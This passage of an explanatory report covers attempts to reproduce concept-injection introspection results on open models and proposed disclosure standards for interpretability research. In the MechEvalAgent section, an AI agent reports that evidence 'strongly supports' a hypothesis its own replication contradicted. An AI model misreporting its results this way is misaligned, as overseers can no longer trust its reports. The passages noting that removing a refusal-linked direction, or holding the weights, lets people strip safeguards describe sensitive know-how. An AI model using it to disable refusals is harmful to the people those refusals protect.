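In the notation R = F(M, D, S), almost all of D is public. Lindsey printed the test prompt, the 50 concept words, the 100 baseline words and the control questions. He also published much of S, including the recipe for the vector, the position where the injection starts and the sampling temperature. He says only that the best layer is about two thirds of the way through the model. The published strength of 2 does not carry over to another model, because it multiplies a vector whose length depends on the model and the layer.

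Outsiders lack Claude's weights, its training data, the details of its training and the code that adds the concept vector. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) say in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that they could not replicate the concept injection experiment directly for this reason.

Outside tests therefore have to use a different model, as did the attempt to repeat Anthropic's SAE results on Llama. A success on an open model shows that the effect is not unique to Claude, but it cannot confirm the 20% figure for Claude. A failure might mean that Claude is unusual, or only that settings chosen for Claude do not suit the other model.

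### Two tests on Llama 3.1 405B

Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model of that generation. One researcher reported on an online forum that 400 trials produced no successes. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) reported in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that the model often detected injections.

| | Forum study | Lederman and Mahowald |
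|---|---|---|
| Layers, out of 126 | 84, then 70, 90 and 100 | 20 to 90, in steps of 10 |
| Strengths | 5 to 18 | 7 to 10 in the main results |
| Concepts | 2 | 821 |
| Number format | FP8 (8 bits per number) | Not stated |
| Trials with injection | 400 at layer 84 | 26,272 |
| Criterion for success | All four of Lindsey's | The reply claims detection, whatever concept it names |
| Replies counted | All | Coherent replies, including denials of having thoughts |
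| Result | 0% | 4.3% to 31.7%, depending on the layer |

The forum researcher chose layer 84 because it is two thirds of the way through the model, like Lindsey's best layer in Claude. Lederman and Mahowald found the highest detection rate at layer 30, about a quarter of the way through, and the lowest at layer 70. The forum researcher tested no layer below 70, and so missed the part of the model where Lederman and Mahowald found most detections.

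Relative depth is a poor guide to the right layer in a new model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study that Lindsey co-wrote, got its best results from Google's Gemma 3 27B at layer 37 of 62, 60% of the way through. That is close to the depth in Claude but far from that in Llama.

The two results hardly conflict at the layers both studies cover. Lindsey's criteria require the right concept, so the fairest comparison is with Lederman and Mahowald's rate of correct identification, which was 12.9% at layer 30 and only 0.7% at layer 80. If the true rate at layer 84 were also 0.7%, the chance of seeing no successes in 400 trials would be

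0.993^400 ≈ 6%

The true rate under the forum study's rules should be lower still, because that study counted incoherent replies as failures, while Lederman and Mahowald excluded them. Suppose 100 trials give 40 coherent replies, of which 12 claim detection and 5 name the right concept. Lederman and Mahowald would report 30% detection and 12.5% identification. Under Lindsey's criteria, the success rate would be at most 5%. Incoherent replies were common in Llama's late layers. If half the replies at layer 84 were incoherent, the rate would fall to 0.35% and the chance of no successes would rise to about 25%.

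Using only two concepts was also risky. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested 500 concepts on Gemma and found that 258 had detection rates below 32%, averaging about 9%. Two concepts drawn at random would both come from this group about 27% of the time. The forum researcher picked concepts that had worked on Claude, "love" and text in capitals, but nobody knows whether they are also easy for Llama to detect.

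The researcher also pointed out that the lower-precision number format might have disturbed the activations. At low injection strengths, the replies were coherent but did not mention the concept. At high strengths, they named the concept but were incoherent. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability depends on something in Anthropic's training. That may be true, but the evidence is weak because the search covered only late layers.

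### Twenty-four prompts on Qwen

A null result can also come from the prompt. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They injected the concept vector only while the model processed an opening message and a fixed reply. They then removed the vector, asked about the injection and measured the probability that the model's next word would be "yes". When answering, the model could therefore rely only on traces of the injection in its stored activations from the earlier text.

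They combined four descriptions of the intervention with six choices of background text. One description was accurate, one falsely said that the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights, one asked vaguely whether any concept seemed salient, and one was poetic. The background choices were an explanation of how a model can use its earlier activations, together with the abstract of Lindsey's paper; meaningless filler of the same length; a poetic text about salience and attention; a piece about gardening; a history of introspection in human psychology; and no text.

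Accuracy was the average of the success rates with and without an injection:

accuracy = [P(yes with injection) + P(no without injection)] / 2

With the accurate description and no background text, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one, so accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Adding the explanatory document raised these probabilities to 39.9% and 0.8%:

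(0.399 + 0.992) / 2 ≈ 70%

The vague question did better, with 68% accuracy on its own and 84% after the meaningless filler. Accuracy also reached 84% when the explanatory document accompanied the false description, but one combination that used the accurate description scored only 42%. High accuracy did not require an accurate description of what the researchers had done, which suggests that the model could not distinguish one kind of intervention from another.

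The same accurate explanatory document had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B, lowering accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Accuracy with the document was 88.6% on a larger Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. A team that tried only the plain question on the smaller Qwen, or only the explanatory document on Llama, would have reported that the model cannot detect injections.

Prompts mattered less in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which tested seven wordings on Gemma 3 27B and the much larger Qwen3-235B. Three wordings, including Lindsey's original, gave moderate detection rates and no false positives on either model. Requiring a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen. The effect of an unpublished prompt therefore depends on the model and is hard to predict for Claude. Lindsey lists the small number of prompts in his own study as a limitation.

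An image in the prompt can change the result. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, found clean reports of an injected thought in 34.7% of trials with a plain grey image. The rate was at most 2.7% when the model could read a real photograph through its first 25 layers or more.

### A tendency to say yes

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To check, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often.

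Lederman and Mahowald got much the same result with these general-knowledge questions on Llama and Qwen3-235B. They then tried questions closer to the injection prompt. At one layer and injection strength, Qwen said that it could feel its hands in 29% of coherent replies, and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind in 16.3%. It said yes to the real injection question more often than to either of these, so a tendency to say yes explains only part of the effect at that layer. Most of this tendency had not shown up with the general-knowledge questions.

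Lederman and Mahowald also showed each model a transcript and asked whether a different model had received an injection. The model had no evidence about this, but at many layers it answered yes as often as it did about itself. Detection rates from those layers are therefore poor evidence of introspection. At other layers the two rates were far apart, and an earlier version of the paper treated this gap as evidence that the model has direct access to its own state. But the question about another model came in a much longer prompt. When Lederman and Mahowald put the question about the model itself into an equally long prompt, its detection rate also fell in the early layers, so they withdrew the interpretation.

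Wrong answers suggest that the models detect a disturbance without identifying its content. Qwen named a specific but wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those answers were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. Counting every claim of detection therefore measures something different from counting only those that name the right concept, and it gives a different success rate.

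In a smaller model, the tendency to say yes explained the whole effect. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) measured the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" in Llama 3.1 8B. Without an injection, the difference was −3.96 for the detection question. A strong injection at the first layer raised the difference by 3.19 for that question and by 3.22 for factual questions whose answer is no. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases had a correlation of 0.999.

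Hahami and colleagues first counted any rise above the model's normal preference as a detection, and by that measure the same injection appeared to give 97.3% accuracy. But the difference averaged −0.77 after the injection, so the model still favoured "no". A paper that reported only the 97.3% figure would have made the model look almost perfect.

Hahami and colleagues then designed a task that a model cannot solve through a general tendency to say yes. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. It chose correctly up to 88% of the time when the injection was in an early layer, compared with 10% for guessing, but did no better than chance when the injection was beyond layer 8.

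Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an injection from an unusual prompt. In some trials, they left the activations unchanged and began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false positives and a fair number of detections, but both also labelled many of the obsession prompts as injections. When Singh and colleagues added "manipulation of the prompt" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably separate the two. A "yes" in Lindsey's experiment may therefore mean only that something is unusual, but nobody outside Anthropic can run this control on Claude.

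### Entropy and leaked context

*Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post, proposes a more general explanation based on tests of 14 open-weight models. According to this account, an injection disturbs the model and raises its entropy, meaning that it becomes less certain of any answer. The difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" therefore moves towards zero, and a firm "no" becomes a weaker "no" or sometimes a "yes". If the vector stays active while the model writes, it also makes the concept's name more likely to appear, so the model can seem to have identified the concept.

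This account predicts that an injection should push a firm "yes" towards "no", whereas a simple bias towards "yes" would strengthen that answer. The post tested this with questions such as whether the Earth is round. The averages for individual models were mixed, but when the post compared questions by the models' initial preference, strong preferences for either answer usually weakened.

The account would also explain why Lindsey's control showed no effect. Suppose an injection halves every logit difference. A factual question that starts at −10 moves to −5, and the probability of "yes" rises from about 0.005% to 0.7%. A detection question that starts at −2 moves to −1, and the probability rises from 12% to 27%. The factual question's logit difference moves five times as far, but only the detection question produces noticeably more "yes" answers. The larger shift would be visible in the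 logits, but Lindsey's paper reports only how often Claude said yes.

On average, injections raised the logit difference by almost exactly the same amount for detection questions as for factual ones, but the results varied widely between models. Injection moved the detection question 4.14 logits further towards "yes" than the factual questions in one small Qwen model, and 2.83 logits less in a larger one. In another test, the researcher asked each model about one concept and injected either that concept or a very different one. None of the 14 models answered "yes" significantly more often when the injected concept matched the one in the question.

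Pearson-Vogel and colleagues objected that the post left the vector active during the reply, whereas they had removed it before asking the question, so it could not directly push the model to write the concept's name. They also found that Qwen's internal activations often showed which of nine concepts they had injected, a result that general uncertainty would not explain. The best of their 24 prompts yielded 1.66 bits of information about the concept, compared with log₂(9), or 3.17, for perfect identification. But as Lederman and Mahowald argue, this may show only that traces of the concept persist, not that the model recognises them as an injection.

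Uncertainty alone also does not easily explain very high detection rates, because moving a logit difference towards zero cannot raise the probability of "yes" above 50%. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removing a refusal-linked direction from Gemma's activations raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose only from 0% to 7.3%. Uncertainty may therefore explain many weak results but not all of the strong ones.

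*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes a way to separate the explanations further, which is to make the injection so weak that it has no measurable effect on the model's output and then ask the model about it. If the model still detected the injection, it could not be reacting to its own disturbed answers. Two models tested with calibrated injection strengths scored an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

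### Checkpoints from OLMo

Outside researchers can't test the forum study's explanation, that something in Anthropic's training produces the ability, because Anthropic has not released checkpoints of Claude. OLMo's developers do publish checkpoints from each stage of training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used them to find out when OLMo 3.1 32B starts to detect injections. After pretraining, and after further training to imitate good answers, the model often claimed to detect an injection when there was none. It began to distinguish trials with injections from trials without them only after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. At that stage, its detection rate was 9.8 points higher than its false-positive rate.

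The researchers repeated that stage under different conditions, starting from the checkpoint that had learned by imitation. Training on 5,000 pairs of better and worse answers gave a gap of 14.4 points. Training on the better answers alone gave a gap of −13.5, meaning the model claimed detection more often without an injection than with one. When they shuffled which answer counted as better, the gap almost vanished. The contrast between good and bad answers therefore seems to matter. This makes it plausible that two models of similar size could differ because of their later training, but it does not show what caused Claude's result.

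*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, November 2026) used OLMo 3 checkpoints to study the task of finding the altered sentence, this time with nine sentences. It compared the model's answers with those of a linear probe trained on the model's activations. After 8.4 billion training tokens, the probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1% of the time, which is the rate for guessing. At the end of pretraining, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

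The model's score depended heavily on the layer where Rubin and colleagues injected the vector. At the same strength, the model scored 89.6% with injection at layer 0 and 37.7% at layer 6. They had chosen layer 0 and this strength after a wider search because the finished base model answered best with those settings. A researcher who tried only layer 6 would have greatly underestimated the model, as the forum study may have underestimated Llama.

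These results also limit the claim that detection requires preference training. The base model could find an altered sentence without it, although it could not reliably report whether there had been an injection. Finding the sentence may need little insight into the model's own processing, because a probe was right 37.2% of the time even in a network with random weights. Open weights did not guarantee an exact reproduction, since some reruns on random networks failed to match the saved activations closely enough, and the results depended on which version of the attention code the team used.

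### Why developers keep weights and data private

Developers have commercial reasons to keep a leading model's weights private. Training such a model is very expensive, and a competitor with a copy could run it or build on it without paying that cost. Developers also have safety reasons, because they cannot recall weights after publishing them, and anyone who has the weights can try to remove the model's safeguards. The Gemma experiment shows that researchers with access to a model's activations can suppress its refusals without retraining it.

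Developers withhold training data for somewhat different reasons. Publishing the data would add to the risk of copyright lawsuits and could reveal personal information. Knowing which texts were used, and in what proportions, would also be valuable to competitors.

These reasons don't apply to most of the unpublished details of Lindsey's experiment. Anthropic could publish the scores for each layer as numbers, the marks for each concept, and every reply from the trials instead of selected examples. Outsiders could then mark the replies again under Lederman and Mahowald's looser criterion and check whether Claude's wrong answers also favour "apple". An outsider used data of this kind to check Apollo's published AUROCs.

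### What partial access can verify

Three arrangements would let outsiders check more of the result without releasing Claude's weights:

| Arrangement | What outsiders could verify | What they would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Matched experiment: Anthropic runs the same public code on Claude and an open model | The code, the prompts, the marking and the open model's result | Claude's result |
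| Remote access: outsiders send prompts and vectors to a hosted model | The success rate with their own prompts, layers and controls | Which model is running, and how the hidden software changes its activations |
| Outside testers at the company | The model's identity, the injection code and the original records | The testers' account, for everyone else |

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* provides part of a matched experiment, since it has public code and a co-author who ran the original study. To complete the experiment, Anthropic would need to run that code on Claude and publish the results next to Gemma's. If outsiders then reproduced the Gemma result, they could rule out many errors in the code and marking. They would also know that any difference between Claude and Gemma did not come from a change of method, but they still could not check Claude's replies.

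With remote access, outsiders could choose their own tests. The most useful would be the ones that have weakened the case for introspection in open models, such as asking about a concept other than the injected one, or using a strange prompt instead of an injection. Outsiders could also request logits to test the entropy account. The company would need to restrict this access, because a user who can change activations might be able to switch off refusals. It could approve each experiment in advance, or run the submitted code itself and return only the results. Tighter limits on what outsiders can run would let them check fewer of the company's choices.

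Outside testers working inside the company could confirm that the model under test is the one named in the paper and read the code that adds the vector. They could also find out which layers and prompts the original team tried and dropped. Their report would be more convincing if they chose the concepts and the success criterion before seeing any results, and had the right to publish a failure. But nobody else could rerun their experiment, and they couldn't learn on a short visit which part of Claude's training produced the effect, because that would require access to intermediate checkpoints or new training runs like those on OLMo.

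## Disclosure standards that have been proposed and how well they work

Many of the details missing from the studies described so far would have taken little effort to publish. Mechanistic interpretability has no widely accepted standard for reporting or checking experiments, as Lan, Oozeer and colleagues point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026). Conference organisers, interpretability researchers, software engineers and EU regulators have each written rules that cover part of what such a standard would need.

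### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to attach a checklist to their papers. Authors answer each of its 16 questions with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and a short justification. Dalili and Mahdavi print the checklist's full text at the end of their paper on grouped SAE features.

The most relevant question is whether the paper discloses all the information needed to reproduce its main results, as far as this affects its main claims. Authors can do this without releasing code, by providing detailed instructions, a copy of the trained model or access to a hosted one. For closed models, the organisers accept limits on access, such as restricting it to registered users, but expect other researchers to have some way to reproduce or verify the results. Concept injection in Claude fits this rule poorly because registered users cannot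 change Claude's activations.

Other, more specific questions require authors to report how they split their data, which settings they used and how they chose them. If they include error bars, they have to explain what varied between runs, such as the seeds or the prompts. Authors who release code should include the exact command and software environment.

Authors should also disclose whether preliminary or failed experiments used additional computing power, though they don't have to describe those experiments. A reader may therefore learn that a team did ten times as much work as it reported, but not which layers or prompts it tried and dropped.

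The main question is weak because authors decide for themselves what information is needed. A team that has never considered which tokens to probe can honestly answer "yes" and leave that detail out. The justifications often add little. Dalili and Mahdavi, for example, justify their answer to the question about settings by saying that the details are in the appendix. This may well be true, but a reader still has to search the appendix for each setting.

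### Matching a claim to its evidence

Two position papers from 2026 concern the wording of claims more than the details of experiments. In "Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims", Lin and Liu (2026) argue that researchers should state what must be true for an experiment to support a causal conclusion. For example, researchers might find that patching an attention head changes a model's answer and conclude that the head normally helps produce that answer. To draw this conclusion, they must assume that the patch did not activate a parallel route that is usually inactive.

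Lin and Liu propose five requirements:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. If it claims a cause, name the strategy that supports the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions would change if it were false, or state what finding would count against it.
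5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu borrow the practice of stating assumptions from econometrics, where researchers routinely debate the assumptions behind a causal estimate. Authors can use any theory of causation they like. The proposal is inconsistent about how much testing it requires. Its opening summary calls for authors to test or stress at least one core assumption. The fourth requirement covers all of them, but authors can meet it by stating what would count against each one. Lin and Liu list three assumptions for activation patching and four for SAEs, so a conference that adopted the proposal would have to choose which version to apply.

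Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, subtitled "Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise", sort claims by the evidence they need. They use a three-level scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and illustrate it with refusals:

| Kind of evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Association: activations at a layer predict whether the model refuses | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
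| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual: for one prompt that the model wrongly answered, a particular change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked on that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

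Under this scheme, a probe study or a high label score for an SAE feature is evidence of the first kind, and an ablation study is evidence of the second.

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to specify the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they are considering, and the explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. In a circuit study, specifying the interventions would include stating the kind of ablation. Listing the indistinguishable explanations would be useful when repeated searches find circuits with different edges that work equally well. Researchers would then claim only that one of those circuits, or something they have in common, explains the behaviour.

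Neither proposal would lead papers to disclose every important detail. A paper could state its causal assumptions perfectly and still omit the rule for breaking ties, which determined the outcome of Sheng and Fu's comparison of attention heads.

### Guidelines that researchers can revise

Lan and colleagues start from a dispute over how small neural networks learned a mathematical task. Two peer-reviewed studies proposed contradictory mechanisms. A third later found that both were partly correct but couldn't be compared directly because their methods differed.

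Lan and colleagues propose a public platform rather than a finished checklist. Researchers could use it to post criticisms, failed replications and partial results about a paper at any time. Much of this information already exists, but it is scattered across forum posts, chat servers and private messages. Users would turn recurring advice into draft guidelines, debate each one on its own page and revise it as evidence came in. The platform would also record which assumptions each claim depends on and warn everyone following the claim if one of them was refuted.

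One of their models is MIAME, a 2001 biology standard for experiments with microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once. MIAME lists the minimum that researchers must report so that others can interpret, reproduce and compare such experiments. The guidelines that Lan and colleagues give as examples instead advise researchers on which tests to do. They recommend running a method on scrambled labels or a random model, trying several sets of corrupted prompts, and following up a probe with an intervention. The comparison with biology is therefore a better argument for a list of required fields than for the guidelines themselves.

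The platform has no community of users yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it would be of little use without one. They hope to attract contributors by giving public credit for reviews, replications and small corrections, which currently do little for a researcher's career.

Some proposals are narrower. Méloux and colleagues want circuit studies to routinely report how stable their results are, and Sheng and Fu want these studies to state their extraction and tie-breaking rules and include a random baseline.

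### Rules for studies that use language models

Software engineers have written more detailed rules about prompts and model versions. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration of 22 researchers, separates requirements from recommendations. Authors must report the exact model version, every setting they configured that affects the output, and the date of the experiment. They should also report default settings, a checksum that identifies the model file, and any quantisation, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory.

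The rules also require authors to publish every prompt, including templates and the code that fills them in, unless confidentiality prevents it. Authors should describe the exact formatting, including whether they preserved spaces and line breaks, which would reveal stray quotation marks like those that lowered scores in Brittlebench. They should also summarise how the prompts changed during the project, which would show the wordings they tried and abandoned.

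Baltes and colleagues contrast their guidelines with less demanding ones for human–computer interaction research, in which Navarro and colleagues would let authors disclose only the prompts central to their claims. Interpretability researchers have good reason to prefer the stricter rule, because authors often can't tell in advance which wording matters. For deception probes, for example, the training instructions turned out to matter far more than the layer.

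Korn and colleagues asked 105 members of conference programme committees what they expect authors to report about prompts, and compared the answers with published papers. The two differed most on model versions, the reasons for choosing a prompt, and the risk that the prompt affected the result. About 59% of the papers gave reasons for how they built their prompts, and only 23% discussed prompting as a threat to their conclusions.

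*GUIDE-LLM* (2026), a checklist for behavioural science, has another rule that would help interpretability researchers. It requires authors to state each purpose for which they used a language model and to complete the relevant sections separately for each model. If an SAE study used one model as its subject, a second to label features and a third to judge the labels, the researchers would have to report on all three.

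### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires documentation from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, but not from outside researchers who study those models. Article 53 requires providers to document how they trained and tested a model, give this documentation to regulators on request, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

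The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's rules for these models by following the code or by other means. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025) has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the transparency chapter, companies commit to keeping their model documentation up to date and to giving relevant information to businesses that build on the model. The Commission provides a standard form for the documentation.

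The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models and goes further on evaluation. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, lists scientific standards in a document based on the code. They cover internal validity (the evaluation measures what it is meant to measure), external validity (its findings hold outside the test) and reproducibility (somebody else can repeat it). The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises a related duty to use the best available methods for bringing out a model's abilities, such as careful prompting, extra computing time and fine-tuning. A company that tried one badly worded prompt and reported that its model lacked a dangerous ability would not meet this requirement.

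These duties do little to help outsiders reproduce interpretability results. Most of the documentation goes to regulators and business customers, and a public summary of training content does not show whether a particular sentence was in the data. The code also calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators without defining the term.

### A minimum record for one result

The table below combines these requests into a record for the invented truth probe at layer 14, which has an AUROC of 0.95. "None" marks a field that no proposal requests by name. The general NeurIPS question about necessary information would in principle cover every field, but only if the authors realised that the field mattered.

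| Field | Who requests it | Entry for the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the claim | Joshi and colleagues; Lin and Liu | Association: a linear probe can read truth from layer 14 |
| Assumptions behind a causal claim | Lin and Liu | Not applicable |
| Exact model | Baltes and colleagues | Chat version, release 1.2, with the file's checksum |
| Quantisation | Baltes and colleagues | None; parameters in BF16 |
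| Model's training data | EU AI Act (from the developer) | Public summary only; overlap with the statements unknown |
| Date of the experiment | Baltes and colleagues | 3–5 March 2026 |
| Full prompts, with formatting | Baltes and colleagues | File of 1,000 statements in the chat template; no system message |
| Labelling rule | None | "True" if a named atlas places the city in the stated country |
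| Discarded statements | NeurIPS checklist, in part | 46 with ambiguous city names; list attached |
| Data split | NeurIPS checklist | 600 to fit the probe, 200 to choose the layer, 200 to test; no city in two groups |
| Tokens that the probe reads | None | Last token of the statement |
| Rescaling of activations | None | Every dimension to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, using the 600 fitting statements |
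| Classifier and penalty | NeurIPS checklist | Logistic regression, C = 0.1, run until it converged |
| How the team chose the layer | NeurIPS checklist | Highest AUROC of all 32 layers on the 200 selection statements |
| Choices tried and dropped | Baltes and colleagues, for prompts only | Two other templates; averaging over all tokens |
| Error bar and its source | NeurIPS checklist | 0.92 to 0.98, from resampling the test statements |
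| Stability under other settings | Méloux and colleagues | 0.78 at layer 18; full results for all layers attached |
| Baseline | Lan and colleagues | 0.51 with scrambled labels |
| Code, command and environment | NeurIPS checklist (encouraged) | One script, with a list of package versions |
| Computing power | NeurIPS checklist | 2 processor-hours, plus 5 for the dropped choices |
| What would count as a successful repeat | None | Within 0.01 using the same files; at least 0.88 on new statements about cities |

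Three of the four fields not covered are details of how to build a probe. These omissions matter because the labelling rule determined what Kumar's probes detected, and the choice of tokens changed the scores in the audit of compliance detectors.

The fourth uncovered field is the rule for judging whether a replication succeeded. Without one, the original team and the replicators can each choose a tolerance after seeing the results. If the replicators get 0.91 on fresh statements, the original team can call this a success and a critic can call it a drop. The entry in the table sets the threshold at 0.88 in advance, although the original team should defend that choice.

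The row for causal assumptions shows a limit of Lin and Liu's protocol. The invented study can skip most of it because the study claims only an association. Lin and Liu intend this, since they want authors to defend causal claims or stop making them. But a reader may take "the probe detects truth" to mean that the model uses this information, so the first row has to be prominent in the paper, not just in an appendix.

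A circuit study would need different fields in the middle of the table, including the kind of ablation, the value that replaces each activation, the threshold and the tie-breaking rule. An SAE study would need the dictionary file, the feature numbers and the prompt that produced the labels.

### What papers and repositories contain

Bai and colleagues tested how well interpretability research holds up when someone reruns the code. Their system, MechEvalAgent, uses AI agents to rerun experiments and complete a checklist. One agent repeats the work from the plan and code without seeing the original report, so it cannot copy the conclusions. Another compares the two sets of results and accepts differences of up to 5%.

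Over 90% of the 30 research outputs evaluated had at least one reproducibility failure. AI agents produced 20 of the outputs, half by repeating known results and half by working on open questions. The other ten were human researchers' repositories for published projects.

Two-thirds of the sample came from AI agents, so this figure is not an estimate for published papers. For the human repositories, Bai and colleagues instead report the average share of checklist items passed, which was 78.9%, compared with 75.0% for the agents' replications and 75.7% for their open-ended projects. But if more than 90% of the 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility item, then at least 28 did. At most two projects passed every item, so at least eight of the ten human repositories failed one or more.

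The pass rule was strict. MechEvalAgent evaluated each project three times, and an item passed only if all three runs passed it. Suppose a flawless project has ten items to check and the system wrongly fails an item 5% of the time. If the errors in different runs are independent, the chance of at least one recorded failure is

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 79%

If the system instead makes the same errors in every run, the chance is

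1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

The second case is probably closer to the truth, because the system usually gave the same verdict in all three runs. Even so, a single failure on the checklist is weak evidence that a project's results can't be reproduced.

Some failures also had little to do with reproducibility in the ordinary sense, such as code that repeated an earlier calculation or did not contribute to the project's goal. Human experts agreed with more than 80% of MechEvalAgent's verdicts overall, but with only 30–40% of its verdicts on repeated code.

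Other failures were serious. One repository written by humans contained a notebook that would not open because its file was incomplete. In one agent's attempt to repeat the indirect-object study, the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning it favoured the wrong name, but the agent concluded in its report that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis.

Human experts found 87 failures across the 30 outputs. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 others that the experts had not found. Only one person evaluated each output, and all three evaluators were study authors, so it is uncertain how many of the 51 additional reports other experts would accept.

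Bai and colleagues also tested one version of the system that read only the final report and another that could read the code but not run it. Agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average, and both versions marked too many items as failed. A reviewer who reads only a paper and its checklist may therefore be a poor judge of whether the results reproduce.

Lin and Liu checked a sample of ten existing papers for the disclosures they recommend, using a single coder. None of the papers had a dedicated section on causal assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. The coder also recorded no test that could have refuted the claims of the original indirect-object study. This seems too harsh, because the study included a test of whether its circuit was complete, though not under the heading that Lin and Liu recommend.

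In a larger sample of 30 papers, two coders again found no dedicated section. They worked only from each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. An abstract would rarely mention such a section even if the paper had one, so this result is weak evidence that the full papers lack one.

The coders also often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed its assumptions partly or not at all. They gave the same code to 57% of the papers, compared with about 42% expected by chance (Cohen's kappa 0.26). Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement supports their case, because clear statements of assumptions would be easy to recognise. It may equally mean that the coding rules were unclear. The audit shows that authors do not use the proposed format, but it does not show how often they leave important assumptions unstated.

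The evidence about what authors release is better for NeurIPS. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to check a sample of NeurIPS 2025 papers. Of the 687 papers it fully verified, 33% had released code, data and trained weights, 44% had released code and data but not weights, and 13% had not released code. About three-quarters had therefore published code, which the conference encourages but does not require.

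Reporting of computing power was weaker. Salunkhe and colleagues chose 100 of the papers and looked for the processor time needed to produce one central result in each. They could take the figure directly from the paper in only 20 cases, although the NeurIPS checklist has a question about this. Some of the other papers may have reported the total for larger experiments, since Salunkhe and colleagues chose the experiment that needed the least computing power to support each paper's main claim.

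### Objections to disclosure rules

Critics worry that authors will fill in forms without thinking. Lin and Liu concede that a section on assumptions could become a formality. They suggest that reviewers look for real tests and real ways the work could be wrong, and they offer templates for each method. These templates might make the problem worse, because authors could paste the same assumptions into every paper. A record with specific entries is harder to fill in without thinking than a list of yes-or-no questions. An author can write "yes" without checking anything, but anyone with the code can check an entry such as "the highest AUROC of all 32 layers on 200 selection statements".

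Enforcement is also weak. Baltes and colleagues advise reviewers to request minor revisions when a paper omits a model version or setting, and rarely to reject it for that reason. This is sensible for a single omission that the authors can correct, but it means authors lose little by waiting for a reviewer to notice.

A completed form can also give false assurance. The truth probe could be perfectly documented and still be detecting how often a city and a country occur together in text. Lan and colleagues say that guidelines should be one consideration among many and never a certificate of correctness. Bai and colleagues likewise say that passing their checks does not guarantee good research, while failing them points to something specific to fix. Other researchers will probably understand this distinction, but a regulator or a company's customers might not, particularly if an official body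 issued the form.

Disclosure standards also take time to follow and check. Bai and colleagues' experts spent an average of 3.35 hours on each human-written repository, and most reviewers have many papers to read. MechEvalAgent took about an hour. Authors who keep notes during a project could complete the record above much faster than an outsider could reconstruct it. Baltes and colleagues limit the burden by separating requirements from recommendations and letting authors put most of the detail in supplementary files.

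Some researchers think it is too early for standards because interpretability is a young field. Lan and colleagues agree that nobody yet knows exactly what good practice is, and they think guidelines should be tested before anyone relies on them. They want minimal rules that are easy to change. The objection is stronger against rules about method than against rules about reporting. Requiring researchers to replace ablated activations with their average could entrench a mistake, because the right replacement value depends on the question being studied. A reporting rule would only make them state the value they used, which avoids that risk and would help researchers learn which choices work.

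A more basic objection is that interpretability is engineering, so a method that works needs no further justification. Lin and Liu answer that engineers can describe their results without causal language. Lan and colleagues point out that someone still has to define what "works" means. Steering may succeed on a benchmark and fail in ordinary use, and comparing the two requires knowing the prompts, the steering strength and the measure of success.

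### Who repeats the experiments now

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge became an official NeurIPS track in 2026, according to the conference's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, giving researchers a more visible place to publish replications. The track accepts both successful and failed replications, and the journal TMLR reviews the papers. The organisers strongly recommend sharing code but do not require it.

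The track covers only claims published since 2025 in leading machine-learning conferences and journals. That excludes the 2022 study of GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, which much later work depends on. It also seems to exclude forum posts, where interpretability research often appears, and results that companies publish only on their own websites.

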